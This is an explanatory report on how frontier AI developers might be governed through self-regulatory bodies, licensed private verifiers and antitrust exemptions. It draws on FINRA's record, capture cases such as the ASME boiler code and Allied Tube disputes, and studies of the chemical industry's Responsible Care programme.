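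The US Treasury had a similar plan. The government had just improvised two interventions, and both AI companies involved had complained. One intervention, a set of export controls, led Anthropic to temporarily disable its newest models. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. When the article was published, it was unclear who would pay for the regulator or what tests it would run. The administration also circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for frontier labs, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

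The most detailed design comes from Mark Thomas, who first proposed a supervised SRO for AI as a Harvard law student, in the law and national security publication *Lawfare*. He argues that compulsory membership would end the race to cut corners, because no lab would fall behind by obeying a rule that binds its competitors too. A law could also exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust rules, as Congress did for FINRA.

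In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes that the SRO's rules bind any developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models meet. The supervising agency would control this threshold, since existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. The agency could order the SRO to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and could impose its own rule if the response was inadequate. In the ten-firm example, these powers would get the second practice into the standard.

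The SRO's staff would audit developers throughout each model's life, even if the lab uses the model only internally. The SRO could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the agency would handle suspensions and large fines. If the SRO failed to act, the agency could enforce the rules itself. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the SRO, making it less dependent on any one lab. Thomas expects good engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. This is probably his best argument for a private body, because a regulator that cannot hire people who understand the models will have to trust much of what the labs tell it.

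The rule for appointing independent governors looks weak. A candidate would need majority support from the industry governors as well as from the independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but the rule would let the labs block their sharpest critics, who may be best placed to resist capture.

Choosing the supervisor is difficult too. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will follow the politics of the day. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, because it has the most relevant expertise. But Kahn reports that the centre's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. The SEC, which the Treasury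 plan named, has experience supervising SROs but none testing models for biological risks.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy experts, warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the FINRA model leaves some problems unsolved. They point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret. An AI body would produce them quickly, and its access to every lab's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies. It would also need a guaranteed right to examine models, because labs currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time. The science of testing models is also immature. Models outgrow benchmarks, and a certificate may not describe a system that changes the day after it is issued.

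Their main advice on capture is to separate three jobs that FINRA-style plans tend to combine. One group would define what counts as safe, without funding from AI companies. The companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and a separate organisation would carry out the evaluations. This addresses the problem that the people who write a standard may want it to be easy to meet. The first group would still need non-industry money, most likely from Congress.

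The Cato Institute instead proposes several small private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field. One for biological risks, for example, might answer to the health department. Companies might then choose the most lenient body, so the institute also proposes a common federal minimum.

### Competing private verifiers

Other proposals replace the single industry body with a market. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private firms, known as independent verification organisations, to check whether AI systems achieve them. The nonprofit Fathom, which drafted model legislation, favours this approach in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* because one party builds the system, a second tests it and a third sets the standard. Competition should push the verifiers to develop better tests.

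LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes three legislative attempts to give private organisations a role in overseeing AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their handling of risk and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which failed, would instead have rewarded developers that met an accredited private organisation's standards with protection from lawsuits over harm. Connecticut has passed a law that creates a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it.

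A commentary in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act compares verifiers to the outside institutions that judge aircraft, medicines and company accounts. It says that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the US aviation regulator lets Boeing's own employees make some safety findings on the regulator's behalf.

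LawAI, a legal research organisation, objects that under these bills developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. The ten-firm example shows the risk. Suppose one verifier catches half of all cheats and another catches one in ten. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed 16 with the first verifier and 80 with the second. If the penalty is 40, a firm that hires the strict verifier complies, while a firm that hires the lenient one profits by cheating. Firms that want to cheat will pick the lenient verifier, and the strict one will lose their business. Similar conflicts arise wherever companies pay their own auditors, and Nguyen and colleagues consider credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis the closest parallel.

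The government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but only if it found out that the verifier was lenient. Thomas points out that this would mean running its own tests and so repeating the verifiers' work, and officials' lack of expertise was the reason for hiring private verifiers. The government could also assign verifiers to developers, which would remove the incentive to shop around without changing the rest of the scheme.

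LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money, so it has good reason to be strict about losses it would have to cover. Insurance helps much less with a catastrophe. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, and that the government covers a further layer above that.

### FINRA's own record as an objection

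If public supervision makes an industry body strict, FINRA should be strict. The best evidence that it has not always been strict concerns investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers, share sales and restructuring, and who must register with FINRA like other brokers. For *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*, Tuch (2015) collected every disciplinary matter that FINRA brought from January 2008 to June 2013 and found that it had sanctioned "remarkably few" investment bankers.

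To check whether the low number simply meant that investment bankers behave well, Tuch looked up the bankers whom judges had criticised in opinions in Delaware, where courts hear many of the largest merger disputes. In one case, the court found that bankers had secretly manipulated the sale of a company to earn fees. None of the criticised bankers had a disciplinary action on their FINRA record. They are a small and unusual group, but a court had already uncovered and published their conduct, so FINRA could hardly argue that it was too well hidden.

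Tuch considers several explanations, including capture, a lack of expertise, very general rules and FINRA's stated preference for protecting investors. The main rule requires "high standards of commercial honor", which gives an inspector little to measure. These explanations call for different remedies, and only capture would mean that the industry had made FINRA serve its interests. But the SEC supervised FINRA throughout the period without closing the gap, and Tuch doubts that lawsuits or the SEC's own enforcement make up for it. Tuch would still keep self-regulation and improve it, because an SRO can write more detailed rules than the alternatives allow.

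Critics have found similar gaps in other parts of FINRA's oversight. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, as saying that fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one now and then than to comply. SLCG, a consulting firm that advises firms handling securities lawsuits, examined the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labeled none, but SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. Cook told Congress that the new rules encourage firms to drop brokers with bad records, so the threat alone may have had some effect. But the firms SLCG identified still looked risky to it after the rule had taken effect.

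The investment bankers matter most for AI because an AI SRO would oversee perhaps a dozen companies, all rich and politically connected, which makes them more like investment banks than the small brokers who make up much of FINRA's membership. Thomas replies that an agency can watch a dozen labs more closely than the thousands of brokers among whom a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide. He also points out that scandals have led to reforms. In 1994, evidence emerged that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide, and the SEC responded by requiring more public members on governing boards. Both replies have some force, but a regulator that improves after each scandal is poorly suited to AI, whose worst accidents may be irreversible.

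Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, draws a more limited conclusion for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Steele accepts that an SRO could be part of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns of a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The institute's Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, wants workers and civil society to take part, in a role close to that of Ayres and Braithwaite's third party. Neither Hassabis nor Thomas offers them that much. Thomas would let civil society help choose the first independent governors, but would not give outside groups the agency's information or enforcement power.

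FINRA's limits support Steele's point about scope. FINRA regulates brokers but not banks, insurers, investment advisers or even brokers' affiliates, which other agencies have to cover. Thomas accepts a similar limit for AI, since his SRO would deal with catastrophic risks and leave matters such as job losses and copyright to others. Steele and Thomas disagree more about what Congress would do next than about the design. Congress might feel less pressure to regulate everything the SRO leaves out once it had created one, much as the public in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model stops campaigning for a law once a voluntary rule seems good enough.

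## The case that leading firms use safety rules against rivals

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation, which then works mainly for their benefit. If he was right, an AI company's support for a strict safety rule is weak evidence that the rule will make anyone safer, although the company may well be acting responsibly.

### Why industries win and the public loses

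Stigler treats regulation as something industries get from politicians in exchange for votes and money. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep newcomers out, hold back substitute products or help firms fix prices. Established firms often prefer limits on newcomers to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share. Stigler notes that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start up since the board was created in 1938.

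Safety rules that shield leading firms from rivals hurt the public, but the public seldom fights them. Suppose a rule lets four firms charge more and costs 100 million customers $2 a year each. Each firm gains $50 million a year, so it can sensibly spend several million on lobbyists. A customer would have to give up an afternoon to read the bill, and that time is worth more to them than $2.

One of Stigler's examples is a set of rules with a respectable public purpose, protecting roads from heavy trucks. American states limited truck weights in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more. Both kinds of truck wear out a road equally, but a truck running between two stations competes with the railway. Across the states, Stigler also found looser limits where farmers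 owned many trucks and where trucks threatened railways less.

The pattern across states is only suggestive by the standard of Carpenter and Moss, who want evidence that an industry intended and caused the harm. The Texas and Louisiana limits are more convincing because they are hard to explain any other way.

### Raising rivals' costs

A rule that hurts an industry as a whole can still help its largest firms. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains that a firm can profit from a rule that raises everyone's costs if the rule raises the market price by more than the firm's own cost per unit. Unlike selling below cost to bankrupt competitors, this strategy doesn't require the firm to lose money first, and it works even if competitors stay in business, as long as their costs rise.

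Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $50 million a year, whatever its size.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost of the rule as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.25% |
| $1 billion | 5% |
| $100 million | 50% |

The smallest developer would probably close. If all its customers moved to the largest developer, and the largest kept half of the extra revenue as profit, the largest would gain $50 million, which is what the rule costs it. A second closure of the same kind would put the largest developer $50 million ahead.

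The largest developer gains this advantage only because the cost is fixed. A rule that cost every developer 0.25 per cent of revenue would take $250,000 from the smallest and give the largest no advantage. Testing a model for dangerous abilities probably costs about the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, so the cost of AI safety rules is likely to be closer to fixed. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but a small company with a very capable model might do as much damage as a large one. A threshold based on the model, such as the 10²⁶ training operations in Thomas's plan for an AI regulator, would exempt most start-ups but still cover small companies with very capable models.

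A selfish motive does not make a rule bad. If a rule prevents $300 million a year in harm to the public, and weaker competition costs customers $100 million a year, the public is still $200 million a year better off. Deciding whether to object to a rule requires knowing both the harm it prevents and what it costs customers, and nobody has either figure for AI.

Sincere campaigners can make it easier for firms to use safety rules against rivals. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South. The Baptists had moral reasons, and the bootleggers wanted the shops shut so that they could sell more. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers, though it accepts that many of the advocates are sincere.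 It traces the developers' motive to fierce competition, citing a fall of about 80 per cent in quality-adjusted prices since 2023 and a technical lead that has passed among five or six companies, with ten more close behind.

That establishes a motive, but R Street gives no example of an AI safety rule that drove out a competitor. It wants private bodies to govern AI, partly because it expects competition among them to make capture harder. But private bodies can be captured too. In two cases that reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s, companies had used a private safety standard against a competitor.

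### How a boiler code shut out a newcomer

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code is advisory in itself, but 46 states had adopted it by the time of the case. The code required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because an overheated boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a short time delay, which kept it from shutting the boiler down whenever the water surged. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller.

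John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), he and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, to plan a response. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to draw a negative answer. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter in another executive's name. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, as they normally would, and he answered the question he had helped to write. He treated the answer as "unofficial", so the rest of the subcommittee did not have to see it, but it went out on ASME's letterhead.

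Hardin answered that a time delay left no assurance that the water would stay above the dangerous level. This did not follow, because an installer could mount the device a little higher to allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen still told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel complained in 1972. ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning about them suggested by James, who by then chaired the subcommittee. Hydrolevel's sales did not recover. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared its officials without learning that James had helped write the original letter. That became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold for salvage value everything except the lawsuit.

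The Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three, even though James and Hardin had not acted for ASME's benefit. The majority reasoned that if ASME could escape liability by not knowing what its officials did, it would have a reason not to find out. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and worried that it might stop answering them. But ASME had already begun publishing its answers, which was a better safeguard. Reviewing them for publication had turned up a few errors, which it corrected.

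The case fits Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture unusually well. ASME later confirmed that the code allowed time delays, so outsiders can see what the first answer got wrong. There is also written evidence of intent in a 1973 memo, in which a McDonnell & Miller executive praised James for persuading the committees that write codes to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it with helping the company win more than 70 per cent of the market. Without that memo and James's testimony, the affair might have looked like an honest technical disagreement.

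The trial court awarded more than $7 million against ASME, although an appeals court found the amount excessive and ordered a new calculation, while McDonnell & Miller, which had gained from the scheme, settled for $725,000. Penalties like these give a standards body a strong reason to watch its volunteers, but may not deter a company that stands to keep most of a market.

### A packed vote on plastic conduit

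The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt into law. In 1980 the code approved steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed that the code approve plastic too. One of the association's expert panels agreed, so the proposal needed only a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

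Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and their sales agents to pack the meeting. They recruited about 230 new members to vote against plastic conduit, and group leaders with walkie-talkies told them when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which rejected the appeal because the steel companies had not broken any rules.

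Indian Head sued. The jury agreed that Allied had broken no rules and found that it had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but still held it liable for subverting the process. Mixed motives like these are probably common, and they make it more useful to look at what a company did than to search for its "real" reason.

American antitrust law generally protects companies that ask the government for a law that would hurt their competitors. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied argued that it deserved the same protection because so many governments copied the National Electrical Code. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two. It reasoned that everyone expects partisanship in politics, but a private standard helps competition only if safeguards keep members with a financial stake from biasing it.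 A company cannot defend itself merely by showing that it obeyed a standards body's rules if those rules lack such safeguards.

A competitor could sue several AI labs for writing an unfair standard in a private body, but it generally could not sue them for persuading Congress to pass the same standard as a law.

### Rules for balanced committees

Most people who understand a technology well enough to write standards for it work for companies that sell it. The American Society of Civil Engineers accepts this in *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) and considers it ethical for people with a stake to help write standards if the committee balances the different interests and everyone discloses their own.

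The American National Standards Institute, which accredits American standards bodies, has more specific rules. A committee sorts its members into categories such as producers, users and people with a general interest. On a safety standard, no category should normally hold more than a third of the seats. The committee must also announce its work, let affected parties take part, respond to objections and allow appeals.

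Suppose a committee has 12 members, four from each category, and needs eight votes to approve a standard. The four producers can't pass a standard alone or block one that everyone else supports, but if they win over one other member, they can block any standard. In AI, such a member might be easy to find. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on how AI firms fund academic research and control much of the data and computing power that researchers need. Some large users of AI models are also investors in the labs. The labs could therefore have an effective veto even on a committee that obeys the one-third rule.

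Balancing the committee's membership would not have prevented the abuse of the boiler code, because Hardin answered the letter alone. ASME's practice of publishing its answers was a better remedy. The electrical code was vulnerable at the final vote, which companies could swing by paying for enough new members. Due process has to cover every stage at which someone can change or interpret a standard, including the routine ones.

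### Who writes the rules for AI

The best-known early study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts. Fifteen described companies influencing the policy agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence through academic research. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. This is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture than to companies using rules to burden competitors. The findings are informed opinions from before the current disputes, and they are better evidence of which channels worried experts than of how often companies succeeded.

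To find more direct evidence, Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture.

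This is mildly reassuring about public comments, which anyone can submit and read. Private meetings may matter more, and the study did not measure whether agencies changed their rules in response to comments. Tran and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text.

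In Europe, companies influence AI standards while they are being drafted, before the formal vote. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the members it had identified on the main European committee for AI standards came from companies or consultancies, and only about a tenth from civil society. That committee would look unbalanced under the American one-third rule. However, national standards bodies cast the formal votes, so companies cannot pack a meeting as the steel producers did.

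*Regulating AI Agents* warns that industry's role in writing these standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. It is too early to tell whether this has happened, because the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### The 2026 request for an antitrust exemption

Antitrust law became central to the American debate when AI companies asked for permission to slow down together. Agreements among competitors to limit output are normally illegal, and good intentions rarely excuse them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful.

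In Congress, the request became the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July with allies in the House. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Banks's office presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the bill is broader, covering six kinds of risk, including biological and cyber weapons, AI that humans cannot oversee or shut down, and AI that dangerously improves itself.

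The bill contains two exemptions. One lets companies share information and help each other deal with the listed risks. The other lets them agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if they first notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing. A company that relied on either exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to reduce a listed risk. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove this, or if their agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

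These limits are real but leave some gaps. The companies have to notify the government of a slowdown but do not need its approval, whereas FINRA needs the SEC's approval for most of its rules. The notices would stay secret. The bill states that the exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it does not repeat this for agreements to slow down, which depend on the test of exclusive purpose. A slowdown that passed that test would remain exempt even if it reduced the risk only slightly and harmed competition a great deal.

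The idea had come up before July. In June, Representative Bob Latta, one of the bill's House sponsors, had submitted a similar amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The idea drew much more attention in September, after Amodei's essay called for antitrust permission to coordinate a slower pace.

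The Trump administration's response was hostile. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. A moat, in business slang, is a barrier that protects a company from competitors. Outside the administration, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

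In a lawsuit that soon followed, the plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had already agreed to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). For example, if four labs agreed to cut their annual spending on improving models from $10 billion to $6 billion each, each would save $4 billion, while subscribers might pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. But the plaintiffs will need to prove that the labs made an agreement, because companies do not break antitrust law by saying similar things in public or slowing down independently.

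A joint slowdown is an odd way to raise rivals' costs, since labs outside the agreement would catch up. The leaders risk less if new regulation also slows those labs, which may be why Ferguson was suspicious of companies that wanted both. But wanting both is also consistent with a lab sincerely fearing its own technology, because a slowdown that outsiders ignored would do little for safety.

### The labs' reply

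The labs' supporters say that antitrust law blocks even basic cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes this argument in the most detail. Its authors work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. The article describes engineers who find a danger that affects a competitor's model but cannot simply call the competitor, because company lawyers are unsure what the law allows. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter "distillation", in which a company copies a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers.

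Firms also have little official reassurance about antitrust risk. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and getting their opinion on a specific plan can take months. New guidelines would help, but they would not bind private plaintiffs, and the September lawsuit is some evidence that this limit matters.

Just Security also cites as a precedent the agencies' 2014 announcement that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats, which Congress turned into a legal exemption in 2015. This supports the part of the bill that covers sharing information, but not the part that covers agreements to delay products. Companies can share a list of hackers' addresses and still compete on their products, but they stop competing when they agree to delay those products.

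Many antitrust experts think the labs can already cooperate on safety as much as necessary without an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed experts whether AI firms need an exemption to cooperate on safety. Most opposed one but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One thought a standards body could address safety within existing law, and another warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Altman had also written that the labs need not wait for an exemption.

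The experts' position seems right for sharing test results, reporting incidents and agreeing on how to measure risks, but it is less convincing for a joint slowdown. One panel member, citing the engineers' case, doubted that the agencies could weigh lost competition against safety at all. If lawmakers want labs to be able to slow down together, they will probably have to pass a statute that says so.

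The labs can answer the charge that the rules would burden smaller competitors by pointing to exemptions. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal for transparency rules suggested exempting developers below limits such as $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research and equipment. The smallest developer in the earlier example would then pay little or nothing. The exemption would not help a mid-sized competitor, and a rule that costs $50 million to follow might still take 5 per cent of its revenue. Large AI companies also do not all want a strong regulator, since Meta and Nvidia reportedly helped to stall a federal body.

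Examining the bill's text is a more practical test than guessing at motives. Congress could require government approval for a joint slowdown, publish a summary of each agreement that omits sensitive details, and make every agreement expire unless the companies show that the danger remains. A lab that wanted time for safety work would lose little from these changes, while one that wanted to save money or hold off competitors would lose much more.

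## Do firms that join voluntary programmes become safer?

A balanced committee and a careful antitrust exemption would achieve little if firms joined a voluntary programme and carried on as before. The American chemical industry offers the best test of whether they do, because only some companies joined its Responsible Care programme and federal law requires both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions. Researchers can therefore compare the emissions of the two groups.

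### What Responsible Care required

The chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls also found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

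The association made the programme a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. But as King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the codes specified practices rather than results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and saving paper in its offices could have counted.

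Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association did not require an outside check. Its policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* reports that for years only a consultant who added up the results knew how each member was doing. In 1996 the board began giving the names of slow members to one of its committees, which urged them to do more. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure.

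### Members' emissions

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that plants report each year. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Large plants also emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. To adjust for this, the researchers estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit in each narrow branch of the industry and each year, then scored every plant by how far it was above or below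 that level. A plant that emitted 120 units when similar plants emitted 100 would count as dirty, even if a much larger plant emitted 500.

Firms were more likely to join if they were large, mainly made chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognised. One would expect this if firms join to protect a shared reputation. But firms were also more likely to join if their plants were dirty for their size and type, or if they worked in a dirty branch of the industry. That fits adverse selection, although King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

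After 1990, members of Responsible Care improved their scores more slowly than non-members did. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. In one of King and Lenox's estimates, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have led activists and others to focus on the firms that had not joined. If so, the programme made the industry cleaner without changing members much, and comparing the two groups would miss that benefit.

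The finding that members improved more slowly is not very secure. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record in other years, members still seemed to do worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, since the others' membership never changed. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members and so looked dirtier than they were. It is safer to conclude only that members did not improve faster.

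A harder problem is that firms choose whether to join. If the firms that joined were those that expected to find pollution hardest to cut and wanted to learn from others, they would improve slowly even if the programme helped them. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to get around this with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the part of the decision to join that comes from pressures that do not directly affect the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, but would not by itself make Dow clean up a plant in Louisiana. The method would fail if what Dow learned in New Jersey made it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana, so the researchers ran statistical checks for this.

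The published version of their study (2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with a similar plant outside the programme. That is nearly four years of progress lost, since the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year. An earlier draft put the increase at 7 to 9 per cent, but only for air pollution relative to the size of the plant's workforce, and only in some versions of the analysis. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely heavily on either. Both versions of the study support King and Lenox's finding that the programme did not reduce its members' pollution. If membership did make pollution worse, the most likely reason is the moral hazard that Lenox describes.

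### Members' accidents

Responsible Care looks better on accidents than on pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and much the same approach as in their pollution study. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their result depends heavily on how they compared members with non-members.

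| Method of comparison | Accidents at members' plants, per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Raw accident rates | 0.47 more |
| Matching members' plants with similar non-members' plants | 0.66 fewer |
| Instrumental variables | 2.99 fewer |

The raw rates are a poor guide because the firms that joined tended to run more hazardous plants. Matching corrects for differences that researchers can measure, such as a plant's size, but not for those they can't, such as how seriously its managers already took safety.

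The third method relies on a federal rule that made plants capture certain hazardous air pollutants. A firm with a lot of these pollutants had to clean up anyway, so joining Responsible Care cost it little extra. The rule should not have affected accidents directly, because equipment that burns off fumes does not stop a worker from falling or pressure from building up in a tank. By this method, membership cut accidents by 69.3 per cent.

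That figure is hard to accept in full. It implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, almost four times the actual rate at other firms' plants, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The same method gives a reduction of 5.75 accidents per 100 plants in a narrower category, which covers leaks, fires, explosions and accidents linked to breaches of the codes. Accidents in this category could fall by more than the total only if other accidents rose, and those were too rare to make up the difference. Both results are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

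The matching estimate of 0.66 is easier to believe. An effect of that size would still be worth having, since Finger and Gamper-Rabindran calculate that it saved about $180 million a year.

If both findings are right, the same programme reduced accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain this by what each improvement costs a company and what the company gets in return. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance costs and fewer claims, but the law did not limit some of the chemicals in the emissions database, so a company might gain nothing by cutting them. Cutting pollution also tends to require new equipment, while preventing accidents often takes only more attention from managers. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign the yearly reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Workers also had reason to cooperate, since they were the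 ones likely to get hurt.

This is plausible, and it suggests a limit to peer pressure. Peer pressure can get firms to take precautions that would pay for themselves but that busy managers have neglected. It is much less likely to get them to adopt a practice like the second one in the ten-firm example, which costs the industry more than it saves.

The programme also seems to have protected its members' reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied how much an accident at one chemical firm harmed the others. This harm grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the industry set up its programme. Members may have earned some of that protection by having fewer accidents. But the optimistic view of self-regulation depends on firms being harmed by each other's accidents, and a firm that loses less from another firm's accident has less reason to care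 how that firm behaves.

### Compulsory certification

King recalls in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings but then acted on them. It changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside checks and set up a system for disciplining members. In 2002 the programme's vice-president told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

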